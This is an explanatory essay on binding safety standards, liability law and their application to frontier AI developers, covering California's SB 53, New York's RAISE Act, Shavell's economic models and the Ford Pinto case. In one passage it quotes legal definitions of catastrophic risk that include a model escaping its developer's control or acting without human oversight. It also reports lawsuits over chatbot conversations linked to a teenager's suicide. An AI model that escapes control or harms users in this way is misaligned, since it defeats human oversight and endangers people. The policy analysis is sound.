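# Binding safety standards for private developers of potentially dangerous technologies

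## What makes a safety standard binding?

A binding safety standard is a legal requirement to make a product or activity safe, which the state can enforce with penalties or orders. Governments impose such standards on the makers of cars, chemicals, medicines and aircraft and on the operators of nuclear plants. Many of these are private firms that would not have chosen the same requirements themselves. In 2025 California extended the practice to the companies that build the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models, and New York followed that December. The usual justification is that firms left to themselves tend to cause too much harm to people who are neither their owners nor their customers. Economists call such harm an externality. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) begins its study of how regulators write rules from this premise.

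### Promises, private standards, lawsuits and rules

Several arrangements can push a firm to take care without being binding standards, and a petrol station illustrates the differences. It stores its fuel in underground tanks, and a corroded tank can leak into soil and groundwater for a long time before anyone notices.

The station's owner might announce a plan to replace every old tank within five years. That is a voluntary commitment, a safety promise that a firm can withdraw without breaking the law. AI companies' commitments on the gravest dangers began as voluntary ones. Around a summit in Seoul in 2024, a group of these companies promised to publish safety frameworks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated index kept by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, listed six signatories that had not yet done so. Companies that did publish have kept revising their frameworks. METR's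 *Published company policies* lists nine versions of the AI company Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, since September 2023.

A private technical standard comes from an engineering body or an industry association rather than the state. Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing organisation, publishes Standard 1316 for fibreglass fuel tanks. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) reports that the International Organization for Standardization alone has more than 24,000 standards. A buyer or an insurer may insist that a firm follow a standard, but a firm that ignores it breaks no law unless a law refers to it.

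Liability is a court-imposed duty to pay for harm that has already happened. If the tank leaks and ruins a neighbour's well, the neighbour can sue. But nobody inspects the tank beforehand on the neighbour's behalf, and the owner pays nothing if nobody traces the leak, even if the tank is old.

A binding standard imposes an obligation before any harm occurs. *Performance standards for new UST systems*, in the online edition of the US federal code of regulations (eCFR), requires owners to permanently close an underground storage tank (UST) that falls short of the federal requirements, even if it has never leaked.

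Safety rules and lawsuits can operate side by side. Under the American car-safety statute, meeting a federal standard "does not exempt a person from liability at common law" (quoted in the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards No. 301; Fuel System Integrity*, 2026). A carmaker can pass every federal test and still lose in court to an injured driver, except in the unusual case where the court's demand would conflict with the federal standard.

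### From statute to rule to enforcement

A standard usually becomes binding in stages. The legislature passes a statute that states a goal and gives an agency powers, the agency writes detailed rules, and inspectors or courts apply the rules to particular firms. Coglianese and Lazer trace what followed in the United States after a 1984 accident at a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people. In 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace-safety agency, to write rules to prevent chemical accidents, and OSHA adopted them in 1992. Congress had asked for a list of dangerous chemicals and a set of management practices for the firms that use them, but left the content of both to OSHA.

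A stricter safety standard can take more than a decade to become binding. Since the 1970s, federal standard No. 301 has limited how much fuel a car may spill in a crash test. In December 1992, NHTSA asked the public about making it stricter. The agency published an advance notice of its plans in 1995, ran seventeen crash tests with a new procedure, and proposed a text in November 2000. It estimated that the change would cost $35 million a year and save 8 to 21 lives annually once every car on the road complied. Seven carmakers sent comments, as did trade associations, engineering firms, an insurers' research institute and a consumer group. Honda thought the true cost would be at least ten times higher. The insurers' institute and the consumer group wanted a heavier barrier in the test, to represent pickup trucks. The carmakers asked for a gradual phase-in, and NHTSA agreed. The agency published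 the final rule in the Federal Register (2003), the government's official journal. The new rear-impact test began to apply to cars built from September 2006, almost fourteen years after NHTSA first consulted the public.

Safety rules in other industries can move at a similar pace. Speakers at a workshop described by Narayanan and colleagues said that OSHA's rulemaking has seven stages and can take 10 to 12 years. NHTSA took from May 2025 to June 2026 just to delete obsolete paragraphs from Standard No. 301, a process that included public notice and drew three comments, all in favour.

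The last stage is enforcement, without which a rule would only be advice. NHTSA's compliance office has a laboratory protocol for the fuel standard, *Test Procedure FMVSS 301* (2007), so that the government can crash a car and measure the leak itself. Department of Agriculture inspectors may read a meat plant's safety plan and records and take samples. A federal rule can also displace state law, which lawyers call preemption. A state may keep its own standard for the same aspect of a car's performance only if it is identical to the federal one.

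### One hazard, three forms of standard

Coglianese and Lazer classify rules by whether the regulator steps in when a firm plans, when it acts, or when its output reaches the world. American regulators have used all three approaches to address fuel leaks.

A design standard, which Coglianese and Lazer call technology-based, requires firms to use particular means, such as a specified device or material. The federal rule for underground tanks allows fibreglass-reinforced plastic, steel with a non-conducting coating and cathodic protection (an electrical method of preventing rust), or steel inside a jacket that does not corrode. Tanks installed after April 2016 also need a second barrier around the first, with monitoring of the gap between them. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) added that requirement in *Revising Underground Storage Tank Regulations* (2015), ten years after Congress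 passed similar legislation. To prevent overfilling, an owner can fit an alarm, a flow restrictor, or a device that shuts off the flow when the tank is 95 per cent full.

A performance standard prescribes the result, such as a maximum emission or crash force, and lets the firm choose how to achieve it. Compliance can then be measured. In the rear-impact test of Standard No. 301, a moving barrier strikes the back of a stationary car at 80 km/h, overlapping 70 per cent of its width. The car may lose at most 28 grams of fuel before it comes to rest, 142 grams over the next five minutes, and 28 grams in any single minute of the 25 minutes after that. The consumer group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety had asked NHTSA to also require every fuel tank to sit ahead of the rear axle. The Federal Register notice explains that the agency declined because it thought this unnecessary and "too design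 restrictive". A 1996 Ford Mustang with its tank behind the axle had passed the test.

A management-based standard makes the firm analyse its own risks, write a plan to control them and follow it. The regulator examines the plan and how the firm carries it out, and two firms may comply with quite different precautions. One example is the EPA's rule for sites that store oil, issued under the Clean Water Act. *Oil Pollution Prevention and Response; Non-Transportation-Related Onshore and Offshore Facilities* (EPA, 2002) revised the rule, and the current text is in the eCFR's *General requirements for Spill Prevention, Control, and Countermeasure Plans*. Where experience suggests that equipment could fail, the owner must predict how much oil would escape, which way it would run and how fast. A manager with authority to commit the necessary resources has to approve the plan. Oil-handling staff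 need training and at least one briefing a year, and the owner must keep signed inspection records for three years.

Few rules are of only one type, so the labels fit single clauses better than whole regulations. The oil-storage rule is built around a plan, but it also requires physical containment such as dikes or retaining walls. The tank rule mostly specifies materials and devices, although its official heading is "Performance standards".

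Regulators also differ in when they check compliance. Under self-certification, the maker declares that its product meets the standard and the regulator checks afterwards, as with cars in the United States. Under prior approval, nobody may sell the product or operate the plant until a regulator has approved it, as with certain medical devices, which need approval from the Food and Drug Administration.

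Regulators can use either moment of control with any form of standard. Coglianese and Lazer observe that some regulators require advance approval of a management plan and others do not. American meat processors don't need advance approval for their food-safety plans, but an inspector can later find a plan inadequate and the firm in violation. The owner of a new underground tank files a notice within 30 days of bringing it into use and certifies that the installation was sound. The owner can support that certification with an inspection and approval by the agency, or with only a completed checklist from the manufacturer.

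### How a private standard becomes law

Agencies seldom write technical content from scratch. A 1995 federal law directs them to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies, in which engineers and companies agree on specifications and test methods, and to explain to Congress when they don't use a suitable one. Speakers heard by Narayanan and colleagues said that OSHA's standards are not meant to be novel either.

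Incorporation by reference is the strongest way to borrow a private standard. When a rule cites a private document, the document "has the force and effect of law", according to guidance from the Federal Register, as if the agency had printed it in full. Congress authorised this to limit the volume of published regulations.

Under the procedural rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2015), incorporation covers only the edition that the Director of the Federal Register has approved, not future revisions. A private committee therefore cannot change anyone's legal duties by amending its own text, but the law can fall behind engineering practice until the agency acts again. Incorporation also means that people may have to get part of the law from a private publisher. The Office of the Federal Register does not distribute copies, and its *Incorporation by Reference in the CFR* refers people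 who want one to the standards organisation or the agency concerned.

A looser method is to name a private code as one accepted way of complying, as the tank rule does with Standard 1316. A fibreglass tank must follow a code of practice from a nationally recognised association or an independent testing laboratory, and the rule lists 1316 as one that qualifies. The owner can also try to persuade the agency that another type of construction protects health and the environment equally well.

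### The vocabulary of AI law

AI statutes reuse many of these mechanisms under new names. The model for the American ones is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) of September 2025. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, provides its text in *California SB 53* (2025).

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. Under SB 53, the term covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Most of the more demanding duties apply only to large developers.

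California's law defines catastrophic risk as, roughly, the risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Legislators changed the threshold during drafting. In July 2025, the bill's casualty threshold was more than 100 deaths, according to a committee analysis for the California Assembly. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same definition as California's final text, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York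 Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* notes.

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states which dangers it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Companies first wrote these voluntarily, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes their provisions on oversight and updating as "intentions". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve developers' frameworks and found the commitments so vague that outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had kept them.

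Under California's SB 53, a large frontier developer must now write a framework, publish it and comply with it. A developer that breaches its own framework can be fined up to 1 million dollars per violation, but only the state's Attorney General can seek the penalty in court. This is a management-based standard, the approach that Coglianese and Crum (2025) recommended for AI in *Leashes, not guardrails*, arguing that fixed barriers are unrealistic for it. The duty is binding, but the developer still partly controls its content, because it may make a material change to its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

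Two questions therefore matter for any such standard, in AI as in older industries: who sets the requirement, and who checks that the firm has met it? For fuel leaks from cars, a public agency sets the limit in grams, and the government runs crash tests to check the maker's declaration. In California, the AI developer sets much of the requirement itself. According to the July 2025 analysis, the bill prescribed no particular standard for safety plans, and the enacted text lists topics a framework must cover without fixing how safe a model has to be. The legislature also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 to meet opponents' concerns, according to a September 2025 analysis for the California Assembly. New York has moved somewhat closer to the older pattern. Its amended act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write and enforce rules, according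 to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so the department could eventually require more than developers have required of themselves.

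## Why do firms take too little care, and how far can lawsuits correct it?

Even without a binding standard, a firm spends something on safety, because an accident can destroy its plant, injure its staff and drive customers away. But it stops when another dollar of precaution no longer saves it a dollar of expected loss, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. For society as a whole, more spending is worthwhile until another dollar no longer saves a dollar of everyone's expected loss, including that of neighbours and bystanders.

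Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, gives a numerical example in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002). An accident would cost its victims 100. With no care, it has a 15% chance of happening. Moderate care costs 3 and lowers the chance to 10%, and high care costs 6 and lowers it to 8%. Adding the cost of care to the expected harm gives 15 for no care, 13 for moderate care and 14 for high care, so moderate care is best. Moving from moderate to high care would cost another 3 but reduce the expected harm by only 2. An injurer who never has to pay for the harm takes no care, because care costs money and the benefit goes to someone else.

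Liability can correct this by making the injurer pay for the harm. Under strict liability, the injurer pays for all the harm it causes, however careful it was. Under the negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than a court thinks reasonable. In Shavell's example, both rules lead the injurer to take moderate care, as long as the courts treat that level as reasonable. A strictly liable injurer faces the same total costs as society, so it chooses moderate care, which has the lowest total, 13. Under negligence, it can spend 3 on moderate care and owe nothing, or take no care and expect to pay 15.

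### A worked example

Both results assume that the injurer can pay and that the victim sues and wins. Suppose a safeguard costs a firm $10 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $5 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. The safeguard prevents $25 million a year in expected harm, so society gains $15 million if the firm buys it.

A firm worth $1 billion can't lose more than $1 billion, even if it is certain to lose in court. If a safeguard would save the firm an expected half a percent of that, or $5 million a year, the firm will decline it if it costs more. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) defines a party as judgment-proof if it can't pay in full what a court has found it owes. The term covers large companies as well as poor individuals, because it depends on the size of the harm relative to the party's assets.

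A firm that could pay the whole $5 billion may also decline to buy the safeguard, because a court might not hold it liable. If the chance of liability is 60%, the safeguard saves the firm an expected $15 million a year, which is enough to justify buying it, but at 30% the expected saving falls to $7.5 million, which is less than the safeguard costs.

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, puts both problems into one formula. Let x be spending on care, p(x) the chance of an accident given that spending, and h the harm. Society wants to minimise

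x + p(x) · h

while a strictly liable firm minimises

x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

where q is the chance that the victims sue successfully and y is what the firm owns. For the $10 million safeguard, the firm buys only if q times the amount it could pay exceeds $2 billion. The two weaknesses multiply. A firm worth $3 billion buys if it is certain to lose in court, and a firm that can pay in full buys at a 60% chance. A firm worth $3 billion that faces a 60% chance does not, because the product is only $1.8 billion.

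The formula leaves out firms' concern for their reputations and future profits. Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), cites research finding that the damage a lawsuit does to a company's reputation deters it more than the money does. A firm that goes bankrupt also loses its future profits. Firms may therefore take more care than the formula predicts, but nothing ensures that the extra care is proportionate to the harm.

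### Safety that buyers cannot see

When the likely victims are a firm's own customers, the market can sometimes give the firm a reason to take care, as lawsuits would, because people will pay more for a safer product. But they have to be able to tell which product is safer. A car buyer in a showroom can't see how much fuel the tank would leak in a rear-end crash. If one maker spends more on the tank and raises its price, while a rival doesn't, the two cars look alike and the cheaper one sells. The careful maker then has a reason to drop the better tank, even if most buyers would gladly have paid for it. Economists call this a problem of hidden quality, and it can occur without any harm to strangers.

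Both problems affect AI, to different degrees. Trout (2025) observes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that customers notice when a chatbot makes things up, so a developer that fixed the fault would gain business. Buyers have no such experience of rare catastrophes, and most of the victims would not be buyers. Customers would also have trouble comparing developers on those risks. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) find in *Catastrophic Liability* that many laboratories are so opaque about testing and safety measures that outsiders struggle to verify their claims or to assign liability after harm.

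### When rules do better than lawsuits

Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; *Journal of Legal Studies*, 1984) lists four factors for choosing between lawsuits and safety rules: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape suit, and what each system costs to run.

Lawsuits are well suited to ordinary accidents. If a man fells a tree in his garden and it lands on his neighbour's garage, he knew far more about the tree than any agency could, he can probably pay for the damage, and he is easy to identify. Shavell contrasts this with hotel fires and collapsing dams, which can easily cause more damage than the owners can pay for, and with exposure to carcinogens such as asbestos. A man with lung cancer may never learn whether the cause was his workplace, medical X-rays or neither. Judging such a risk may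 also take medical expertise that an agency has and a small firm lacks.

Shavell's companion model compares liability with a uniform safety standard. Each firm knows how much harm it could do, from $10,000 to $100,000, but the regulator knows only the range and must set one standard for all firms. The best single standard makes each firm spend $86.12 on care, which is too much for firms that could do little harm and too little for the most dangerous ones. Liability lets each firm fit its care to its own risk. It does better than the standard when firms have $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of facing suit, and also at $70,000 and 65%. At $60,000 and 50%, the threat of a lawsuit is so weak that the uniform standard does better.

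Using both liability and a safety standard is usually better than using either alone. In the $80,000 case, the best policy is to keep liability and lower the standard to $70. The standard then raises care only among firms that could do less than about $13,000 of harm, while the threat of a lawsuit leads the rest to take more care than the standard requires. This reasoning supports American car law, where passing a federal test doesn't protect a maker from being sued. But once liability is weak enough, adding it to a standard brings no benefit. In the $60,000 case, the best standard goes back up to $86.12, and it alone determines how much care firms take.

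The best argument for relying on lawsuits is their low cost. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, imagines restaurants that can install sprinklers for $2,000. Sprinklers cut the risk of a $100,000 fire from 4% to 1%, which reduces the expected damage by $3,000. Checking whether a restaurant has them costs $500. If the fine for not having them is $100,000, inspecting a random 2% of restaurants is just enough to make owners comply, and the average cost per restaurant is $10 instead of the $500 it would be if all were inspected. A court that investigates only after a fire costs even less, an average of $5, because only 1% of restaurants with sprinklers burn. Owners still install sprinklers, because without them they face a 4% chance of a fire and a judgment against them for the damage.

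The example assumes that restaurants can pay $100,000 and that courts make no mistakes. Shavell says regulation may be preferable where injurers can't pay or causes are hard to prove. The saving also matters less as the stakes rise. For the $5 billion accident, a regulator could spend almost $15 million a year checking on a single firm and society would still benefit overall.

### Making sure that somebody can pay

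If firms take too little care because they couldn't pay full damages, the law can require them to have the means to pay. Shavell (2005) found that people whose assets are worth less than the harm they might cause take too little care and also engage in the dangerous activity too often. He examines two remedies, minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance.

A firm whose insurer pays for accidents has less reason to prevent them, a problem economists call moral hazard. Whether compulsory insurance improves safety therefore depends on how well the insurer can observe the firm's precautions. Suppose the law requires the $1 billion firm in the worked example to insure itself for the full $5 billion, and a court would certainly hold it liable. If the insurer can verify the safeguard, it can cut the yearly premium by up to $25 million if the firm installs it, and the firm will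 spend $10 million to get that discount. If the insurer can't verify it, the premium is the same either way, so the firm won't spend the $10 million.

Insurers have ways of looking. Trout lists monitoring, deductibles, private safety codes and refusing cover to firms that ignore them. He also records the failures that sceptics point to, such as insurers who underprice risks to win customers or who encourage box-ticking. (Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though it did not fund the study.)

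Since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the United States has required operators of commercial nuclear reactors to buy private insurance. If an accident costs more than the policy covers, all operators contribute, up to a fixed amount for each reactor they run. The industry's liability is capped at the sum of these two layers, and Congress decides whether victims get more.

The scheme provides money that a single operator might not have, and it gives every operator a reason to worry about badly run plants elsewhere. It is weaker as an incentive to take care, because the operator that caused the accident contributes no more to the pool per reactor than the others do. The cap also works like a limit on assets in Shavell's formula, since the industry pays no damages for harm above it. An operator still has a very expensive reactor to lose, and it needs a government licence to run one.

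Trout proposes a similar scheme for AI, in which the developer alone would be strictly liable, up to a cap, for a narrow class of catastrophes. He would also require developers to buy insurance from a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the developers it covers. Ordinary policies would be inadequate because they almost always exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, which are among the main ways an AI catastrophe might happen. Trout estimates that one company can buy at most about $20 billion of commercial cover. In Lawfare, Benjamin Gil Friedman proposes a pool without an insurer, in which frontier AI firms would share the residual liability for a catastrophe.

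### Shavell's factors applied to AI developers

Developers know more about their models than any agency does, which is a reason to rely on lawsuits. Friedman adds that a rule tied to a fixed technical threshold can go out of date before it takes effect. But the first argument assumes that a firm will investigate its own risks, and Ramakrishnan thinks that the prospect of a lawsuit discourages this. A developer that tests for a danger and finds it has created evidence for future plaintiffs, perhaps enough for punitive damages, which a court adds to punish especially bad conduct. Careful testing can also help a defendant show that it acted reasonably, so lawsuits give firms some reason to test as well. Still, a firm that never tested has less evidence to hand over, and a binding duty to test would remove the option of not testing.

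Whether developers could pay damages depends on the size of the disaster. Using figures from mid-2025, Trout asks which of them could survive a $20 billion judgment. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, with net assets in the hundreds of billions each. Smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. OpenAI, then valued at $300 billion but losing billions a year, would have needed investors to put in more money. Trout expected the startups to end up either badly exposed or not exposed at all. The largest developers could easily pay for the $1 billion of property damage that counts as catastrophic under California's law. Ramakrishnan also considers accidents costing a trillion dollars or more, which would bankrupt almost anyone.

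A more serious problem is that developers may never be sued for the harm they cause. Some cases do reach court. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss a suit against the chatbot company Character Technologies, and in January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle it along with four related cases. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after conversations with ChatGPT, has sued OpenAI, alleging that it rushed the model to market over the objections of safety staff. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly. Cases like these involve one user, one product and a written record of what the chatbot said. It would be much harder to trace a cyberattack or an epidemic to a developer if criminals had used several models to prepare it. Trout thinks courts are unlikely to hold developers liable for many of the harms that arise when AI agents from different sources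 interact.

The law has other gaps. In Ramakrishnan's example, a carelessly built AI sales agent defrauds a customer, and the developer would probably owe nothing under existing negligence law because the duty to avoid causing purely financial loss is narrow. Courts threw out the disclaimers that once shielded makers of physical goods, but according to *How Should AI Liability Work?* equivalent terms in software contracts are still enforceable. A California statute, however, bars defendants from arguing that the AI acted on its own.

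Running costs, the main argument for lawsuits in the restaurant example, matter little here. A country has only a handful of frontier developers, compared with very many restaurants, so inspecting every developer would cost little relative to the harm at issue.

### Strict liability or negligence?

Much of the recent scholarship concerns which kind of liability AI developers should face. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has persistently advocated strict liability, which the law already imposes on activities that stay dangerous even when people are careful. *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. Weil wants courts to treat frontier AI development the same way. He argues that a negligence claim depends on identifying a precaution the defendant should have taken, and nobody yet knows what precautions would prevent some failures of advanced AI.

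In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil proposes using punitive damages in smaller cases to address harms too large for anyone to pay for. If a failure does modest damage but could have done enormous damage, the court would make the developer pay for the risk it took as well as the harm it caused. Weil would also require developers to carry more insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities increase, according to *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, the Berkman Klein Center's summary of one of his talks.

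The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would impose strict liability for harm such as 100 deaths or $1 billion of property damage within twelve months. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. Every frontier developer that contributed to the model that caused the harm would be liable for the whole sum, so victims could collect from whichever one had money. Businesses that only use the model would be exempt, and contracts that shift the developer's liability onto them would be void. A companion bill (Future of Life Institute, 2026) would class frontier models as products, bringing developers under the law on defective goods.

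Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability, mainly because strict liability makes a developer pay for all the harm its model does, although the developer collects only part of the good. In his example, a model teaches programming to someone who then uses the skill to steal. Few people would want the developer to pay for the thefts. A developer that had to pay whenever someone misused information about medicine doses would make its model refuse such questions far too often. Weil and Shavell reply that governments should subsidise the benefits separately. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not change what the developer gains by blocking a particular answer. His objection is strong against strict liability for all harms but weaker against a rule confined to mass casualties, though defenders also need some dangerous abilities, such as finding flaws in software.

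He also argues that negligence works better when a disaster would bankrupt the developer. His example is a company worth $5 billion that could cause $200 billion of harm and can choose among three safety regimes. The last two columns below, in millions of dollars, follow from his figures.

| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of disaster | Cost plus expected harm to society | Cost plus expected loss to a strictly liable firm |
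|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 4,000 | 100 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,010 | 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,050 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 400 | 205 |

The comprehensive regime is best for society, but a strictly liable firm would adopt only the basic one. A negligence rule can improve on that if courts accept the advanced regime as reasonable care. The firm would then spend $50 million and owe nothing, which is less than the $60 million the basic regime costs it in spending and expected liability. But if courts demand the comprehensive regime, the firm is better off keeping the basic one and risking bankruptcy. So Ramakrishnan is right about the direction of the effect, but on his own numbers neither form of liability leads the firm to adopt the comprehensive regime. A regulator could achieve that if it can check the firm's precautions beforehand and fine the firm whether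 or not anything has gone wrong.

Ramakrishnan disputes Weil's claim that negligence law does not cover unpredictable failures. A court can find that releasing a product at all was careless, and he cites a 2014 Pennsylvania decision that applied this reasoning to a drug too harmful for anyone to use. He found no AI developer that had defended itself by calling its model's dangerous behaviour impossible to predict or prevent. He would make such cases easier to bring by letting a jury infer negligence from the malfunction itself.

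*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that where nobody was at fault, private insurance held by potential victims is more efficient than making developers pay. Such insurance may be a good way to compensate people for small accidents, but it gives developers no reason to prevent them, and existing policies exclude much of the harm a catastrophe would cause.

Neither Weil nor Ramakrishnan thinks lawsuits are enough. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil argues that liability should do more than fill gaps until regulation arrives. Yet in *The limits of liability* (2024), he concedes that liability alone can't solve public-good problems, in which no single firm has enough reason to pay for work that benefits everyone, such as safety research that rivals can copy. Ramakrishnan goes further and calls for government bodies or neutral experts with the power to ensure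 that developers investigate their risks properly.

Trout doubts that money is the main reason developers take too little care. He thinks Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash ready for an accident. He thinks the race between them matters more.

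## Is the core problem the profit motive or the absence of rules?

Trout's remark about Altman and Musk bears on an old disagreement about why companies cut corners on safety. Some people blame the profit motive. They argue that a company that answers to investors will sacrifice safety for returns and bend any rule in its way, so its ownership or purpose must change. Others blame the absence of rules. They argue that companies follow the incentives they face, whoever owns them, and that rules binding every competitor are enough.

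### What rules cannot specify

The profit motive could be the core problem even if no manager is wicked. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) considers a private company that runs a prison under contract. The contract can fix the size of the cells, but it can't fully specify when a guard should use force. The company keeps whatever it saves, so it cuts costs in areas the contract doesn't cover. A public manager on a salary gains little from such cuts, so has less reason to make them, but also has less reason to look for better ways of working.

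Safety rules have gaps because inspectors can't check everything. An inspector can measure leaked fuel, but can't easily tell whether an engineer with doubts about a design felt free to raise them. The more owners gain from savings, the harder managers will press for them where inspectors can't see. Owners also gain from weaker rules, so they will pay lawyers and lobbyists to get them. If this is right, a new rule mostly moves the corner-cutting to where it is harder to detect.

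### A race between two developers

A simple game supports the missing-rules view. Two AI developers each choose to be careful or hasty. Each earns 6 if both are careful and 3 if both are hasty. If only one is hasty, it earns 8 and the other earns 1.

| One developer's choice | Earnings if the rival is careful | Earnings if the rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 6 | 1 |
| Hasty | 8 | 3 |
| Hasty, with a penalty of 3 | 5 | 0 |

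Whatever its rival does, each developer earns 2 more from haste than from care. Both therefore choose haste and earn 3 each, although they would earn 6 each if both chose care. A penalty of 3 for haste makes care more profitable whatever the rival does, so both choose care and earn 6. Both developers have the same motives as before the penalty.

Any penalty above 2 would work, provided the developers expect to receive it. If inspectors catch haste only half the time, a penalty of 3 averages 1.5 for a hasty developer, and haste is again more profitable. The penalty must also apply to both firms. If it applies to only one, that firm chooses care and earns 1, while its unregulated rival earns 8.

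The numbers could stand for influence over how AI develops instead of money, in which case two founders with no interest in profit would face the same choice. Trout suspects something close to this of Altman and Musk. Changing one firm's owners also has the same weakness as regulating one firm. Owners who valued care for its own sake at more than 2 would choose care whatever their rival did, but against a hasty rival they would still earn only 1, and might not stay in business for long.

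The game includes only the two developers. Both gain from the penalty, so they have reason to ask for it. But if most of the harm fell on strangers, as in Shavell's model of care, two hasty firms might earn more than two careful ones. The penalty could still make them careful, but they would both lobby against it, and the profit-motive view's warning about bent rules would matter much more.

### The Ford Pinto

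People who blame the profit motive usually cite the Pinto, a small car that Ford began selling in 1970. Its fuel tank sat behind the rear axle, where a collision could puncture it. Mother Jones (1977) published calculations from an internal Ford memorandum about fuel fires. Ford estimated that changes costing $11 per vehicle would total $137 million for 12.5 million cars and light trucks, and would prevent 180 deaths, 180 serious burn injuries and the loss of 2,100 vehicles. It valued that benefit at $49.5 million, using $200,000 per death, $67,000 per injury and $700 per vehicle. In the popular version of the story, Ford had calculated that paying off burn victims was cheaper than fixing the Pinto.

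Gary Schwartz, a law professor at UCLA, corrected this in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). The memo concerned fires after rollovers, not rear-end collisions, and it covered vehicles from every manufacturer selling in the United States. Ford wrote it for NHTSA to object to a proposed rule. Ford took the value of a death from NHTSA's own figures for the cost to society, and did not estimate what it would owe in court.

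The Pinto was not unusually deadly overall, either. *Polishing up the Pinto* (Danley, 2005) cites figures collected by Schwartz, which show 7.0 fatal accidents involving fire each year per million Pintos on the road, compared with 7.3 for small cars generally and 6.8 for all vehicles. In 1975 the Pinto's overall death rate was 8.7% below the average for subcompacts. But its rate of fatal rear-end accidents with fire, the kind of crash that made it famous, was about 22% above that of comparable cars, although the comparison group included the Volkswagen Beetle, which had its engine rather than its fuel tank at the back.

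Other evidence about Ford's decisions is more damaging than the memo. A 1972 Pinto stalled on a California freeway, another car hit it from behind, and the fire killed the driver, Lilly Gray, and badly burned her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw. According to the record in the California Court of Appeal's *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981), Ford rushed the project, with targets of 2,000 pounds and $2,000 for the car. In Ford's own tests at 21 miles per hour, the impact drove the tank forward and punctured it. The record also showed that a stronger rear structure, a smooth axle, a better bumper and more crush space would have cost $15.30 a car and made the tank safe at 34 to 38 miles per hour. The judges saw "conscious and callous disregard of public safety in order to maximize corporate profits". But they were reviewing a verdict against Ford, and the law required them to resolve conflicting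 evidence in the plaintiffs' favour.

One document in that case supports both views. In April 1971 Ford managers discussed a report on the cost of meeting fuel-safety limits they expected from the government. The report recommended waiting until 1976 to add a protective "flak suit" or a bladder to the tanks of all affected Ford cars, at $4 to $8 each, because the delay would save $10.9 million. So Ford did plan to put off safety work to save money. But its engineers based the plan on the dates and test speeds they expected from NHTSA, and no federal limit on leaks in rear-end crashes yet applied. Even where a federal car standard did apply, the maximum fine for a related series of breaches was $800,000, less than a tenth of the saving.

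Ford's rivals also wanted profits, and their cars varied in safety. Danley notes that the Chevrolet Vega passed rear-end fuel tests that the Pinto failed. But a prosecution witness in a later criminal trial of Ford conceded that the Pinto's bumper was about the same as those of the Vega and two other small cars, and called them all bad.

### Do public owners obey the rules more often?

If firms break safety rules because of the profit motive, public bodies doing the same work should break them less often. Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, tested this on two American environmental laws. They followed 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities, each serving at least 10,000 people, under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. They adjusted for facility size or population served, past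 violations, the local economy and the state.

Public bodies did worse under both laws. Publicly owned power plants and hospitals were about 9% more likely than private ones to violate the Clean Air Act, and about 20% more likely to be "high-priority violators", meaning serious and often persistent offenders. Public water utilities had 14% more health violations, such as exceeding a limit on a contaminant, and 29% more monitoring violations, such as failing to take samples on time. Monitoring violations depend more on management and less on the quality of the local river.

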